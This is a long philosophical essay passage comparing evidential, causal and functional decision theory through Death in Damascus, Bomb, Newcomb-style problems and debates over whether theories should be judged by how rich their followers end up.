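Carl refuses because paying $1,000 won't change whether the house has termites. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse, and a defender of EDT could cite this as a reason to pay. But this comparison leaves out the people who would pay and have termites, who lose the million without receiving a letter. XOR Blackmail is a stronger case against EDT than the smoking lesion because Eve goes wrong without having a false belief or being ignorant of her own desires.

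### Death in Damascus

CDT has trouble with a problem that Gibbard and Harper made famous in 1978. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. Death has already written down where he will look for her, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. She knows that Death will be wherever she goes.

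Carl holds Death's location fixed when he evaluates his options. If *d* is his credence that Death will be in Damascus, then:

- staying is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − *d*)
- fleeing is worth 1,000,000 × *d* − 1,000

Whichever option Carl chooses, he then has a reason to switch. Suppose he expects to stay. He then expects Death to be in Damascus, so fleeing looks worth $999,000 and staying looks worth $0. Once he decides to flee, he expects Death to be in Aleppo with him. Staying now looks worth $1,000,000 and fleeing looks worth −$1,000, so he changes his mind again.

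James Joyce argues that Carl shouldn't act on either calculation. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes his principle of Full Information, under which an agent should act on an evaluation only if it uses all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. Carl's own leanings are evidence about where Death will be. If he flees on his first thought, he has ignored some of that evidence, so his mistake is partly in his beliefs. His deliberation settles when the two options look equally good, at *d* = 0.5005. He is then 50.05% confident that he will stay and 49.95% confident that he will flee, and he can break the tie arbitrarily.

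Ahmed showed in 2014 that a problem remains. Suppose Carl can pay $1 to let a coin decide where he goes, and the coin is truly random, so even Death can't predict it. (Yudkowsky and Soares set the original story in a deterministic world, so the coin has to be an exception.) Using the coin gives Carl a 50% chance of survival, while his tie-breaker gives him none, because Death can predict it.

| | Value under EDT | Value under CDT, once Carl's beliefs settle |
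|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $499,500 |
| Flee | −$1,000 | $499,500 |
| Buy the coin | $499,499 | $499,499 |

Carl turns down the coin to save a dollar, and he would do so whatever he believed about Death's location. Under CDT, tossing the coin is worth the average value of staying and fleeing, minus $1, and that average can't be higher than the value of the better option.

*Death in Damascus*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes another objection, which Yudkowsky put to Joyce. Suppose that as part of the same decision, Carl can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. He buys it because he evaluates both staying and fleeing as if he had about an even chance of survival, which makes the ticket look worth about $5.50. But he is also certain that he will die wherever he goes, which implies that the ticket is worthless.

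Gibbard and Harper accept the instability. In their view, whatever the agent does, she will learn afterwards that the other choice would have saved her. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* adds that the result depends on what Death can predict. If he can't predict how an undecided agent will break the tie, indecision gives her an even chance of surviving for free, so buying the coin wastes money and CDT does better than EDT. EDT seems to do better only when Death can predict the tie-breaker but not the coin.

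In that hard case, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends staying undecided. An undecided agent can be sure that she will die, so either definite plan looks better than indecision. But once she settles on a plan, the other one looks better. Buying the coin isn't stable either. If she is confident that she will use it, Death's location no longer depends on hers, so going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance without the fee. CDT may therefore permit nothing at all, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward". To make that conclusion more appealing, he imagines that the agent will lose her arms if she uses the coin. If she were confident that she would toss it, she would have a good reason to go straight to Aleppo and keep her arms.

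This is a problem for CDT, because the agent has all the relevant facts and still gets no answer. In another post, Schwarz writes that he would like decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent. He thinks those instructions should cover such cases, but he isn't sure what they should be.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends CDT by questioning the stipulation. Lu asks how Death could foresee how Carl will break the tie if Carl himself can't. Lu argues that studying Carl's past wouldn't be enough, because Carl has never met Death before, and that simulating his deliberation would only lead Death to the same tie. This objection is weak against Yudkowsky and Soares's version. Carl's ignorance of his own tie-breaker doesn't prevent a better-informed observer from predicting it, just as someone who knows a random-number program's starting value can predict its output.

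Lu also suggests that people favour the coin because they read a false belief into the story. He compares two goalkeepers who both save 99% of penalties. One watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, so a device that randomises the kick at that moment would defeat him. The other picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the device is useless against the second goalkeeper, and that people want Death's coin because they imagine Death is like the first. But if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary kicks, players who use the device will score far more often than players who don't. A kicker who knows exactly when the goalkeeper chose his side could therefore still want the device.

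### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Carl's beliefs about the facts are correct, since he never thinks that he can escape Death. His mistake is to evaluate each act with what they call a malformed hypothetical, in which Death's location is unrelated to his own. In their view, CDT's hypotheticals keep too few correlations between the act and the world, and EDT's keep too many, as when Eve treats refusing to pay as bad news about termites.

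Their alternative, FDT, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's *decision function*, counting everything that depends on that function. A decision function is a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, values and observations and returns an act. More than one physical system can compute the same function. Two working calculators both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good predictor is related to the agent in the same way, because the predictor's model of her has to produce the same answer she does. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. A coincidence doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

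Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *F* the agent's decision function and *x* what she has observed. Each theory recommends the act *a* with the highest value of:

- EDT: E(*V* given *x* and act = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* given *x* and do(act = *a*))
- FDT: E(*V* given do(*F*(*x*) = *a*))

E stands for expected value, and "do" marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes, and then updates whatever depends on that variable. Carl intervenes on his act, while Fiona intervenes on the output of her function. Eve and Carl rule out every possibility that conflicts with what they have seen, but Fiona uses an observation only to determine which output she is choosing, and she still counts situations in which she would have seen something else.

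In Newcomb's problem, Fiona imagines the prediction changing along with her output, so she takes one box. In the lesion problem, she smokes because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her choice. When she gets the letter about termites, she refuses to pay, because a different output would change when such letters arrive but not whether the house has termites. In Damascus, she imagines Death's book changing to match her choice, so she values the three options exactly as EDT does and buys the coin. Without a coin on offer, she stays at home and saves $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) likewise presents FDT as solving the counterexamples to both older theories.

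### Supposing the impossible

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If *F*(*x*) is one-boxing, it is as impossible for *F*(*x*) to be two-boxing as it is for 6,288 + 1,048 to be 3,159. To evaluate two-boxing, Fiona therefore has to suppose something impossible. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, objects that nobody has explained how to do this.

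Mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive an absurdity. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If Fiona reasoned this way, she could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars.

Her probabilities would also become incoherent. Fiona presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she makes the supposition, and arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The laws of probability don't allow someone to be certain of a claim and less than certain of what it implies. Schwarz also asks whether FDT would give different answers in other problems if it gave a different answer in this one. If so, Fiona might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

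Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions. Their equation works only if someone supplies a diagram of what depends on the function, and they say that finding a way to infer these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether unproved conjectures are false, and that ordinary people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. The comparison with conjectures helps while Fiona is still working out what her function will return, but it helps less once she knows, yet she is supposed to be able to evaluate two-boxing even when she is almost certain that she will take one box.

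Schwarz also rejects the charge that Carl's hypotheticals are malformed. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carl imagines his act changing while his decision function stays the same, which is like imagining a working calculator that gets a sum wrong. Schwarz replies that someone who imagines taking one box can also imagine that their decision function recommends it. In that case the predictor is wrong, as she sometimes is. Schwarz's reply seems right when the predictor is fallible, but in Damascus Carl has to imagine a mistake by a predictor he knows is never wrong.

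### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues against FDT with a case in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

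EDT and CDT both recommend Right, but FDT recommends Left. Suppose Fiona, who follows FDT, values her life at $10 million. She reasons that if her function returns Right in response to the note, she loses $100. If it returns Left, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and not placed a bomb. She then has only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of far less than a cent.

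MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. The agent in Bomb is certain where the bomb is, and she is right, so a false belief didn't cause her death. Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle could cover near certainty. FDT's recommendation also doesn't depend on any doubt about where the bomb is.

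Some defenders attribute the death to bad luck. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that people who would take Left almost never face a bomb, and quotes a comment comparing MacAskill's objection to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for boarding it. But the passengers didn't know the plane would crash. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who learns this before take-off and stays in her seat. If we judge the agent by what she knew, as we did the mine rescuers, the comparison supports MacAskill's objection.

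The defence works better if we judge *policies*, which specify a response to every possible observation, by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the note. Abram Demski proposed this standard in comments on MacAskill's draft. By this standard, taking Left even after reading the note is an excellent bet, and losing it doesn't necessarily mean the agent reasoned badly. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found that she prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. That objection fails because ordering whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer is the better policy even by her original probabilities.

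*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) presents a harder case for the policy defence. Everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if she predicts that 30 years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. FDT recommends cutting it off, although by then you have been awake for decades. Nearly all followers of FDT who wake up will face this terrible choice, so it doesn't take bad luck to end up there. Their defenders have to say that waking up is worth losing a leg, even though keeping the leg wouldn't put anyone back to sleep.

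The agent might instead question what she has read. One commenter on MacAskill's essay thinks she is more likely to be wrong about the predictor than to have seen it make an error. Suppose there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor was a fraud who placed the bomb by tossing a coin. If the agent knows that she would take Left, then once she sees the bomb, fraud is about 500 trillion times more likely than an error by a genuine predictor. A reasonable person could hardly keep believing the story MacAskill stipulates. Fiona would still take Left, because she uses the probabilities from before she saw the note. With the values above, she would take Right only if her original credence in fraud was higher than about 1 in 50,000.

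The agent might also doubt that she is the real person. The predictor ran a simulation of her, so perhaps the simulation is the one reading the note. If so, taking Left would lead the predictor to leave the bomb out and save the real person $100. How confident the agent should be of this depends on what she expects to do. Suppose that she gives the simulation and the real person equal weight when both would see the note:

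- If she expects to take Right, both of them see it. There is a 50% chance that she is real, and taking Left is far too dangerous.
- If she expects to take Left, the real person sees it only after an error of 1 in 10²⁴. She is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left is safe.

In the second case, even CDT recommends Left, as long as she cares about the real person. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because she is no longer certain what taking Left would do. So the two sides are back to disagreeing about what she should believe, specifically whether the danger is known, rather than about an unusual rule for acting on a known danger.

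The reply therefore depends on details that MacAskill leaves open. Another commenter asks what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left, so anyone who sees a bomb must be real and should take Right. If it sees a bomb, the agent's values matter. A selfish agent would take Right, because a simulation that is about to end gains nothing by saving someone else $100, while a real person who took Left would burn. The 2026 essay makes a similar point, and adds that if we stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, the agent knows that she isn't the simulation. We could also suppose that the predictor worked without a simulation. FDT would still recommend Left if the prediction depended on the agent's decision function, but the agent would have no reason to doubt that she was real.

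People disagree partly because they read the story differently. In the comments on the 2021 defence, one person argues that for an agent who would take Left, the scene with the note is almost entirely "a figment of predictor's imagination". Another replies that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. MacAskill treats the bomb's presence as a fact that the agent has to work with. A defender of FDT may treat the note as an input to the agent's function and ask what the function should return for it, whether or not anyone ever reads such a note.

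### Where hypotheticals belong

If hypotheticals were part of the world model, a stipulation of accurate beliefs would have to cover them too, and it would be unclear whether Carl satisfied it. Yudkowsky and Soares keep hypotheticals separate from the world model, comparing them to notes on scratch paper. A test supports this separation. Suppose a bystander asked Carl and Fiona to bet on where Death will be if Carl flees, with the bet called off if he stays. Both would bet on Aleppo. They could agree on every bet of this kind and still evaluate fleeing differently, so the difference doesn't seem to lie in their expectations about what will happen.

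But agents construct hypotheticals partly from beliefs. Carl needs to know what his act causes, and if he thought that Death would choose a city tomorrow by reading his mind, he would have a false belief in the ordinary sense. Fiona also needs to know which things depend on her decision function. It makes sense to count these beliefs about dependence as part of the world model and the method of turning them into a hypothetical as part of the decision rule, so the hypothetical is a product of both.

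This division works well for CDT because people broadly agree on how to test claims about causes, but it is less secure for FDT. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. He argues that whether it computes a different function or writes the same answers in another notation depends on how people interpret the display. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators depend on the same underlying function, whatever their users take the signs to mean. If MacAskill is right, nobody can stipulate that Fiona's beliefs about dependence are accurate, because there is no fact for them to match.

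People can disagree about what would have happened even when the facts about dependence are clear. If Carl flees Damascus and dies in Aleppo, he will think that he would have lived if he had stayed. Fiona will think that Death would have been waiting for him in Damascus. They agree about Death's record and how he makes his predictions. Carl can only go to one city, so nothing they observe will show which of them is right.

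## Judging decision theories by how well their followers do

We can count the money people take home from a decision problem, or calculate their average payoff from the problem's description, even if we can't observe what a different choice would have brought them. Some philosophers have therefore tried to choose between decision theories by asking which theory's followers end up richest. Using averages avoids the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, but a rule's followers may still be poor for reasons unrelated to the rule.

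### The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich, and David Lewis used the taunt as the title of a 1981 paper. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

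1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. This follows only if the difference in wealth between one-boxers and two-boxers is due to the quality of their choices, and not to luck, false beliefs or unequal opportunities.

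Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Their predictor is right 90% of the time, so one-boxing returns $900,000 on average and two-boxing returns $101,000. Chloe points out that she might have been lucky and won $1,001,000. Erica replies that the more often they play, the more likely their average winnings are to be close to $900,000 and $101,000.

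False beliefs need more care, because some versions of Newcomb's problem describe only what the agent believes. In Nozick's original version, she has enormous confidence in the predictor. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this doesn't tell us who actually gets rich. If the predictor were a fraud who filled the box by tossing a coin, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. To solve this, Greene imagines a situation in which the true chances match the agent's credences, and calculates the averages there. He compares judging a rule by how people with false beliefs fare to blaming a flu treatment for failing to cure patients who only think they have flu.

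### Unequal opportunities

Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor gave them less to choose from. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 did as well as she could, because she would have had nothing if she had taken only the opaque box.

Lewis accepted that two-boxers know the predictor has richly rewarded the irrational choice in advance. People often shorten his reply to "the predictor rewards irrationality", but Greene thinks this is misleading, because the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whether or not they are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the reply is convincing only if we already know that the winning rule is a bad one. In their example, a predictor pays only people who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Their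 wealth wouldn't impress us, because we know how badly they choose elsewhere. But the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells supports Lewis with an analogy called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one only if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed person takes one box and makes about $1,000,000, while a green-eyed person takes both and makes about $1,000. The blue-eyed person is richer, but each month she needlessly gives up the $1,000 in the other box. Suppose Newcomb's predictor scans the agent's brain and predicts one-boxing whenever she finds a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells argues that this property explains the wealth of one-boxers just as eye colour explains wealth in Bluecomb.

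A one-boxer can answer that people in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no evidence about the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, people don't know what the brain scan showed, so their choice does give them evidence. The analogy will persuade only those who already think that this evidence is irrelevant to the choice.

The philosopher Adam Bales argues that the debate ends in deadlock. He proposes that comparing two people is fair only if their circumstances are the same apart from their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides can accept this, but a defender of CDT thinks a decision makes a difference only to what it causes, so the comparison is unfair unless both people face the same boxes. If making a difference includes providing evidence, the comparison can be fair even when the boxes differ. The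 argument therefore defeats CDT only if we have already rejected CDT's view of what a decision makes a difference to.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a problem in which a perfect predictor fills three crates. People who choose crate A leave with $1,000,000, and people who choose crate C leave with nothing. Yet followers of CDT seem to end up choosing C. They rule out A because B is never worse and sometimes better, and once they're sure they won't choose A, C is never worse than B. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that they do better than one-boxers who face the same boxes. Here, anyone who chooses C faces three empty crates, so CDT's defenders can say only that no other choice would have done better. Bales replies that this is enough, because showing that C is the worse choice still requires a comparison that is unfair by CDT's standard.

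### The Yankees and Red Sox bet

Defenders of EDT face the same taunt when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, so their followers usually find the million missing. Followers of FDT leave the thousand behind and usually find the million. Ahmed replies that two people face the same choice only if they have the same information, and someone who sees a million has different information from someone who sees an empty box.

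Frank Arntzenius proposed a harder case for EDT in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, of which the Yankees win 90%. An agent must bet on one team in each game:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If Eve hears that she will win, she values a bet on the Yankees at $1 and a bet on the Red Sox at $2. If she hears that she will lose, she values them at −$2 and −$1. So she bets on the Red Sox every time, and her average result per game is

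0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70.

Carl reasons that the message alone doesn't reveal which team will win. He bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price reply that this comparison mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, Eve also thinks the Yankees are the better bet. Afterwards, she should compare herself with people who have heard the same message. Among those told they will win their bet, Red Sox bettors make $2 and Yankees bettors make $1. Among those told they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. Given what Eve knows when she chooses, she can't foresee that betting on the Red Sox will leave her worse off.

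Schwarz accepts that Eve's bet isn't foreseeably worse in this sense, but asks why we should judge rules by it. Ahmed measures a rule by the payoff it leads the agent to expect when she chooses, using probabilities conditional on each act. That amounts to asking whether the rule agrees with EDT, so the argument for EDT assumes EDT. The original argument seemed to rely only on the plain fact that one-boxers end up richer, but it is just as plain that people who bet on the Yankees do too.

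But Wells shows that Carl earns his steady 70 cents only if his world model has a gap: he has no beliefs about which bet he will make. Suppose Carl hears that he will lose. If he expects to bet on the Yankees, he must also expect them to lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. CDT recommends the Yankees only if his credence that they will win is above two-thirds. After this message, that credence has to equal his credence that he will bet on the Red Sox, so he can't confidently plan to bet on the Yankees. Because Carl's success requires this gap, the example doesn't compare EDT and CDT in agents who understand themselves equally well.

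### Newcomb Coin Toss

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could turn the taunt around, and concluded that there wasn't one. Wells thinks he has found one by giving everyone the same opportunities. In his problem, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill that the agent must pay. She can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and then operates a light:

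- If the box contains the cheque and she predicted that the agent would take it for free, she turns the light on.
- If it contains the bill and she predicted that the agent would pay for it, she turns the light off.
- Otherwise, she tosses another coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without seeing it. If the predictor is perfect, EDT assigns these values once the agent has looked:

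| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, paying is a sure sign of the cheque, whereas taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the bill. When it is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign of the bill, but paying leaves a one-third chance of the cheque. So Eve would pay for the box whatever she saw. She knows this in advance and expects it to cost her $2,000 on average, so she pays the $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. Carl never pays for anything and gains $1,000 on average.

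Ahmed objected in 2020 that Eve and Carl start with different evidence, because each knows which rule they will follow later. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where Eve expects a full box and Carl expects an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT fails too.

Wells argues that Eve's loss can't be blamed on her inability to commit herself in advance to taking the box for free, because Carl can't commit himself either and still does better. This is a good argument, but CDT's followers sometimes wish they could commit themselves too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast, Carl would gladly commit himself to taking one box. A two-boxer who counts Eve's regret against EDT has to explain why Carl's doesn't count against CDT. The two-boxer would probably say that committing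 himself at that stage would cause the predictor to fill the box, but this explanation relies on causal reasoning again.

Weatherson has another game that avoids Ahmed's objection. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has reliably predicted the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. The player receives:

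| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "Up" after heads. After tails, Eve reasons that if she says "Down", the demon has probably predicted this and will guess tails, so she will get 44. If she says "Up", the demon has probably predicted that she says "Up" every time. He then learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so she will get 34 on average. She therefore says "Down". The demon can then tell that the coin landed heads whenever she says "Up", so she never wins the 400 and averages 42. A version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "Up" after tails as well, so the demon always guesses at random and the average is 127. Other versions of CDT differ about this case.

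The prize of 400 is available only after heads, so it doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails, which is the only point where they differ. If the prize were below 60, Eve would be richer on average. Average wealth in this game shows which strategy would have been best to adopt before the coin toss, but neither theory bases its recommendation after tails on that. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, though he doesn't think his game refutes EDT.

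### Which long run counts?

If wealth isn't a fair test, defenders of CDT need another account of how rationality relates to doing well. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe first suggests comparing two people as if they faced the same boxes equally often. She asks how a one-boxer would do in the long run that a two-boxer expects, where the opaque box is usually empty. In that comparison, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing.

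Erica objects with a game in which a player chooses one of two doors. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door she thinks the player won't choose. Whichever door Chloe chooses, she expects an average of $20 from it and believes the other would have paid $80, so her test makes both choices irrational. Chloe tries using a long run in which the money is behind each door half the time. This doesn't help, because if the money's position stays fixed while people's choices vary, the predictor can't be equally reliable about all of them. Chloe is then comparing people whose choices the predictor can foresee with people whose choices she can't. Chloe has made their opportunities equal by ignoring what she knows about the predictor's reliability.

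Chloe finally gives up on finding a single long run for everyone. She compares how much wealth each choice wastes in the circumstances that go with it:

loss from *A* = average return from the alternative − average return from *A*,

where both averages are for the circumstances that someone who chooses *A* should expect. One-boxing has a loss of $1,000 and two-boxing a loss of −$1,000. Each door has a loss of $60, so she may choose either.

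This test doesn't always favour the choice that makes people richer. In another game, envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 only if a 90% reliable predictor forecast that the player would take Y. People who take X average $10 but could have had $20, a loss of $10. People who take Y get $20 but could have averaged $90 from X, a loss of $70. Chloe takes X and averages half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Chloe compares Erica to someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly.

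Erica accepts that leaving the thousand dollars behind didn't cause the million to be in the box. She still thinks she deserves credit for the million, because leaving the thousand was evidence that the million was there. Gallow has shown that a defender of CDT can connect rationality with creating wealth, but the connection depends on a causal view of who created the wealth.

### Testing rules instead of acts

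Greene thinks the two sides are running different experiments. A pharmacist who tests a drug varies the treatment and controls for everything the treatment doesn't affect. If we vary people's *acts* in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes adds $1,000. But we could instead vary their *decision theories*, starting when they can still adopt one. Their theory then affects the prediction, so people with a one-boxing theory do better, even when both boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion problem, people's theories don't affect who has the lesion, so a theory that recommends smoking does better. Greene calls theories that aim to do best in this second kind of experiment *success-first* theories.

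Greene isn't fully satisfied with any of the theories of this kind that he examines in detail. Edward McClennen proposed that agents should stick to resolutions they have made, but this doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor when the boxes are in front of her. Christopher Meacham proposed that agents should act as they would have committed themselves to act, given their initial credences. On a causal reading, what this recommends depends on how likely the agent would have thought, before she had any evidence about the date, that the prediction was still in the future. Greene's experiment also can't cover cases in which the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, because no theory the agent adopts can affect that forecast.

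Even with a perfect success-first theory, the best rule to adopt would not always recommend the best act. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares this to chess. Checkmate determines who has won, but a good player follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early. Similarly, it may be best to be a cooperative person, even if some of that person's acts are not the best ones available. MacAskill also points out that the best rule to adopt depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow a different theory. Greene excludes such cases because they punish people for their theory instead of their acts. But he still needs the premise that an act is rational if the most successful theory recommends it. His main argument for it is that it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap once we have set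 aside bad luck, false beliefs and lack of ability, but many two-boxers accept that it sometimes is.

### Fair problems and deception

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no rule does best in every problem, since someone could always decide to punish its followers. They claim that FDT appears to do at least as well as EDT and CDT in *fair problems*, their informal term for problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.

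Without the first condition, we could make the followers of any rule lose. Suppose we tell an agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend A, so their followers get nothing. An agent following "Bad Decision Theory", which recommends the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, gets the $10. This example comes from the discussion below *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online defence of FDT.

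The essay itself considers a subtler deception called Newcomb's Revenge. A predictor simulates the agent, makes the simulation believe it is in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and gives the real agent $1,000,000 only if the simulation takes both boxes. Fiona's simulation takes one box, so she leaves with $1,000, while Carl leaves with $1,001,000. In Newcomb's Apology, the predictor pays if the simulation takes one box, and the two results are reversed. Fiona may know exactly what is going on in both cases, but her simulation has a false belief. The accuracy condition therefore has to apply to every copy of the agent whose choice affects the outcome.

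The essay argues that we can ignore deceptive problems because each one has a mirror image that cancels it out. This works only if the two are equally likely or important, and real deceivers have no reason to keep them balanced, since a swindler will exploit whatever way of reasoning is common among the victims. A better reason to exclude deception when comparing rules is that a loss caused by a false belief doesn't show that the rule was bad. But someone who wants a rule to use in a world full of swindlers can't ignore deception. One commenter asks why an AI system should assume that it has accurate beliefs about which problems it might face.

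Accurate beliefs don't always make the comparison fair either. In the Cosmic Ray problem, Eve's results depend on which of two accurate expectations she starts with, so we would have to specify which one she has before judging EDT by those results.

The second condition, that the outcome depends only on behaviour, is meant to exclude a predictor who scans Carl's brain and punishes him for following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box. But they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Only behaviour matters, yet Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve may win. Intuitively, we should compare her result with Carl's when the punisher has a copy of Carl instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how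 to make such substitutions in general.

### What the outcome depends on

Schwarz objects that defenders of each theory will interpret "depends on" differently. If an outcome depends on any act that is evidence for it, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares count the problem as fair because the contents depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Schwarz can see a reading on which FDT does best in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

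The result also depends on which people we count. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin people unless they pay $1, and is very good at predicting who will pay. Fiona would refuse, so she rarely receives a threat. But if the blackmailer threatens her by mistake, she is ruined, while Carl would have paid the dollar. FDT does better if we count everyone the blackmailer considered, and CDT does better if we count only the people who received a threat. Abram Demski judges policies by the probabilities that held beforehand, so by his standard we should count everyone the blackmailer considered. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents get into it. This makes the calculation definite, but a critic who thinks that rationality means making the best of one's present situation has no reason to accept Demski's standard.

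Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks followers of FDT do worse however we count. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this isn't a fair problem, because the outcome depends on the father's behaviour as well as the son's. But in one of their main examples, an agent and her psychological twin each choose whether to cooperate, and what she wins also depends on what the twin does, so they would need to explain why the father is different.

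### What payoff comparisons can establish

Payoffs do reveal a bad rule when nobody disputes that the opportunities were equal. In a version of Wells's game without the predictor and the light, the agent either takes the box for free or pays $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain an average of $1,000 a month, and people who pay lose an average of $2,000. Both groups face the same odds on the coin, and their choices neither cause nor indicate what is in the box. EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking it for free, so their defenders can agree that the people who pay are poor because they choose badly. The same is true of Ben, who knew the chance of a flood and never bought insurance.

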